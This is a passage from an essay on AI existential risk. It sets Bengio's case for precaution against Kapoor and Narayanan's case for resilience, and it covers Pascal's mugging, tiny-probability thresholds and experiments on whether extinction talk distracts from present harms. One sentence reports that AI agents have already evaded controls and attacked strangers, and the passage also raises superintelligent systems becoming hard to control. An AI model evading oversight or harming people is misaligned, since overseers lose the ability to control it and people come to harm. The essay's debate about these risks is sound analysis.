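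Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, by Price's rough count. He suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could threaten the whole species. A 5.6% risk is more than half a million times that limit.

The comparison is inexact because the aviation figure is for one flight, while Bengio's 5.6% covers a decade of AI development worldwide. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day, so serious accidents are almost certain over a year. If we applied Price's limit to each new AI model, and companies released 1,000 models in a decade, the total risk could reach about 1 in 10,000, which is still far below 5.6%. But that would be an expected 800,000 deaths, so even this strict limit may allow too much risk.

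Astronomers issue an international warning when an asteroid larger than about ten metres has a 1% chance of hitting Earth, as happened with the asteroid YR4 in early 2025. They then take more measurements before anyone has to commit to an expensive mission. For YR4, these soon ruled out the predicted impact. A risk can therefore be high enough to justify research but too low to justify drastic action.

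Price also thinks that people who dismiss a catastrophic risk need stronger evidence than people who want to investigate it. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), which Toby Ord co-wrote, supports this with simple arithmetic. Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a 10% chance that its argument is wrong and the risk is really one in a million. The overall risk is then

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

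or one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's estimate. Anyone who gives a minuscule probability for an AI catastrophe therefore has to be extraordinarily sure of their reasoning. But this doesn't make a high estimate correct, since worried people can be wrong too.

### Pascal's mugging

Reasoning by expected value can lead to absurd conclusions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gave the best-known example in his 2007 post *Pascal’s Mugging*. A stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless you give him five dollars. You hardly believe him, but if you think there is a probability p that he can kill N people, the expected loss is p × N lives. He can name any N, so however small p is, he can make the expected loss large enough that you should pay. Nick Bostrom turned this into a dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (2009), in which a mugger persuades the philosopher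 Blaise Pascal by promising him a vast number of happy days.

In another dialogue, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger points to future generations. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for a billion years and each lives for a century, ten quadrillion people could still be born. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion would then save ten million expected lives. Counting future people can make almost any precaution look worthwhile, so the case for action is more convincing if it holds when only people alive today are counted.

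One solution, which *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* defends, is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The paper argues that expected value is a good guide because someone who accepts many similar bets will usually end up close to the average payoff, even if each bet happens only once. That reasoning fails if a bet is so unlikely to pay off that nobody would win it in a lifetime of trying.

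Thresholds also create problems. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, classify rules for such cases as "reckless" or "timid". A reckless rule requires giving up something good for a tiny chance of something sufficiently better. A timid rule can require turning down an enormous prize to avoid a tiny drop in the chance of winning. Suppose you are certain to get a year of happy life, and someone offers you ten years with a 99.9% chance, then a hundred years with 99.9% of that chance, and so on. Each trade looks good, but after 20,000 of them you have about two chances in a billion of getting anything. If you refuse at some point, you have to explain why that particular drop of 0.1% was too much.

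AI risk is not a Pascal's mugging if its probability is anywhere near most experts' estimates. Bengio cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 5%. Even 0.1% is well within the range that people act on. An American's chance of dying in a car crash in a given year is roughly one in 8,000, and most people consider that reason enough to wear a seat belt. Bengio's argument also doesn't depend on infinite losses, because many outcomes short of extinction would be bad enough to justify action.

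A probability of any size can also be too arbitrary to act on. We have no reason to think the mugger is more likely to kill people if we refuse than if we pay, so the two possibilities roughly cancel out. For AI, we have some evidence in one direction, since agents have already evaded controls and attacked strangers. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we often don't know whether a proposed restriction would raise or lower the risk. They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that we might find out through research. That is a reason to do the research, but a much weaker reason to ignore the risk until the research is done. Astronomers didn't ignore YR4 while they were working out whether it would hit Earth.

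### What precaution costs

Bengio wants public oversight of the most powerful AI and limits on who can use systems that nobody has shown to be safe. Kapoor and Narayanan think that strict limits would be expensive and hard to enforce. The effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons has required a treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, even though the need for enriched uranium makes bombs easier to control. AI has no such bottleneck, because the main techniques are widely known. To keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, governments might have to ban open-weight models, license companies, approve each release and tighten the rules every few years.

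Governments have overreacted to new technology before. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving the government a way to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released his own software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

Kapoor and Narayanan are especially wary of measures that rely on emergency powers. A president can restrict a few AI companies by order, without persuading a legislature or organising thousands of hospitals and local governments. This makes such measures tempting even if they work badly, and they bypass the procedures meant to prevent abuse. The sceptic in Bengio's FAQ also raises the danger that fear of extinction could give an authoritarian government an excuse to monitor everyone's keyboard.

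Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, over restrictions. They would help hospitals and power companies find their own security faults, build early-warning systems, protect whistleblowers and hire more technical experts in government. These measures would be useful whatever happens with AI. Restrictions could fail all at once if somebody leaked a model's weights or found a cheap way to train one, and they could leave AI in the hands of a few companies.

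Bengio accepts that AI could bring enormous benefits, but would rather find a cure for cancer a bit later than risk everyone's life or freedom. He points out that some of the loudest calls for speed come from people who would profit from it while everyone else shared the risk. He answers concerns about surveillance by saying that democracies already monitor large money transfers and nuclear material without watching everybody. He thinks authoritarian rule would itself increase the risk from AI, because a leader whom nobody can challenge is more likely to act on a false belief. He would restrict access only for superhuman systems that nobody has shown to be safe, and would speed up useful work on specialised systems.

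These replies answer the charge that precaution is unreasonable better than the charge that it won't work. Bengio suggests putting the most powerful AI under neutral international organisations, but nobody has created one with the necessary authority, and a single organisation is also a single point of failure. Resilience is limited too, because it works best against disasters people can recover from, and extinction isn't one of them. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that governments have invested little in resilience so far.

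The two approaches overlap more than the argument between them suggests. Bengio wants many layers of defence, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. If restrictions can delay the spread of a dangerous capability by only a few months, governments should use those months to fix the systems that the capability threatens.

The conflict is over open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor favour them because they spread power and let more people build defences, but acknowledge that releasing them could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Restricting them might help contain such a system but would give the largest companies more power. No compromise removes this tension, so a government has to decide which danger to give more weight.

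### Present harms and extinction

That choice also tests Bengio's fifth reason, that catastrophe and present harms belong on one spectrum. He sees discrimination and the concentration of power in a few companies as examples of a wider alignment problem, in which AI systems and the corporations behind them pursue goals that don't match society's needs. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adds that present harms can make other catastrophes more likely. For example, if AI-generated lies destroyed trust in health authorities, a later pandemic would be harder to stop. The paper doesn't estimate how likely such chains of events are.

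Narayanan and Kapoor take present harms just as seriously, but they think that if AI remains a normal technology, inequality, job losses and mass surveillance will matter far more than a hostile superintelligence. They doubt that these harms would end humanity. They disagree with Bengio over priorities but, like him, support transparency and better information about how people use AI.

Some critics go further and say that talk of extinction is itself harmful. In June 2023, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop discussing an AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. It argued that such talk helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price found this reckless, because *Nature* had no comparable body of experts to show that the danger was negligible.

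In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one version of the claim, that warnings about extinction make people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about extinction, present harms or the benefits of AI, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated AI's potential to cause various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

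The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't lower people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms, and in the first experiment those ratings rose by 0.18. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

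One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This was just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. Without the correction, three or four of the 69 hypotheses they had registered in advance would be expected to look significant by chance. The larger third experiment found a small change in the opposite direction, which could also have been chance.

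This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses, but it doesn't cover the effects of reading such headlines for years. Participants could also give every danger a high rating, whereas a newspaper has one front page and a research agency has a limited budget. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, which is a more cautious claim than the paper's title.

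The claim about institutions is harder to test. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms. It concludes that the experiment counts against distraction among individuals but leaves open questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Bengio, by contrast, thought in 2023 that publicity about extinction risk had sped up political discussion of AI regulation, and so had done more about present harms than any earlier campaign.

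*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms by increasing hype and investment. It points out that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear. Even if the talk did increase investment, someone would still have to show that the extra money came at the expense of work on present harms. Researchers could check grant records to see whether funding for work on bias fell where funding for work on extinction rose, or whether both grew.
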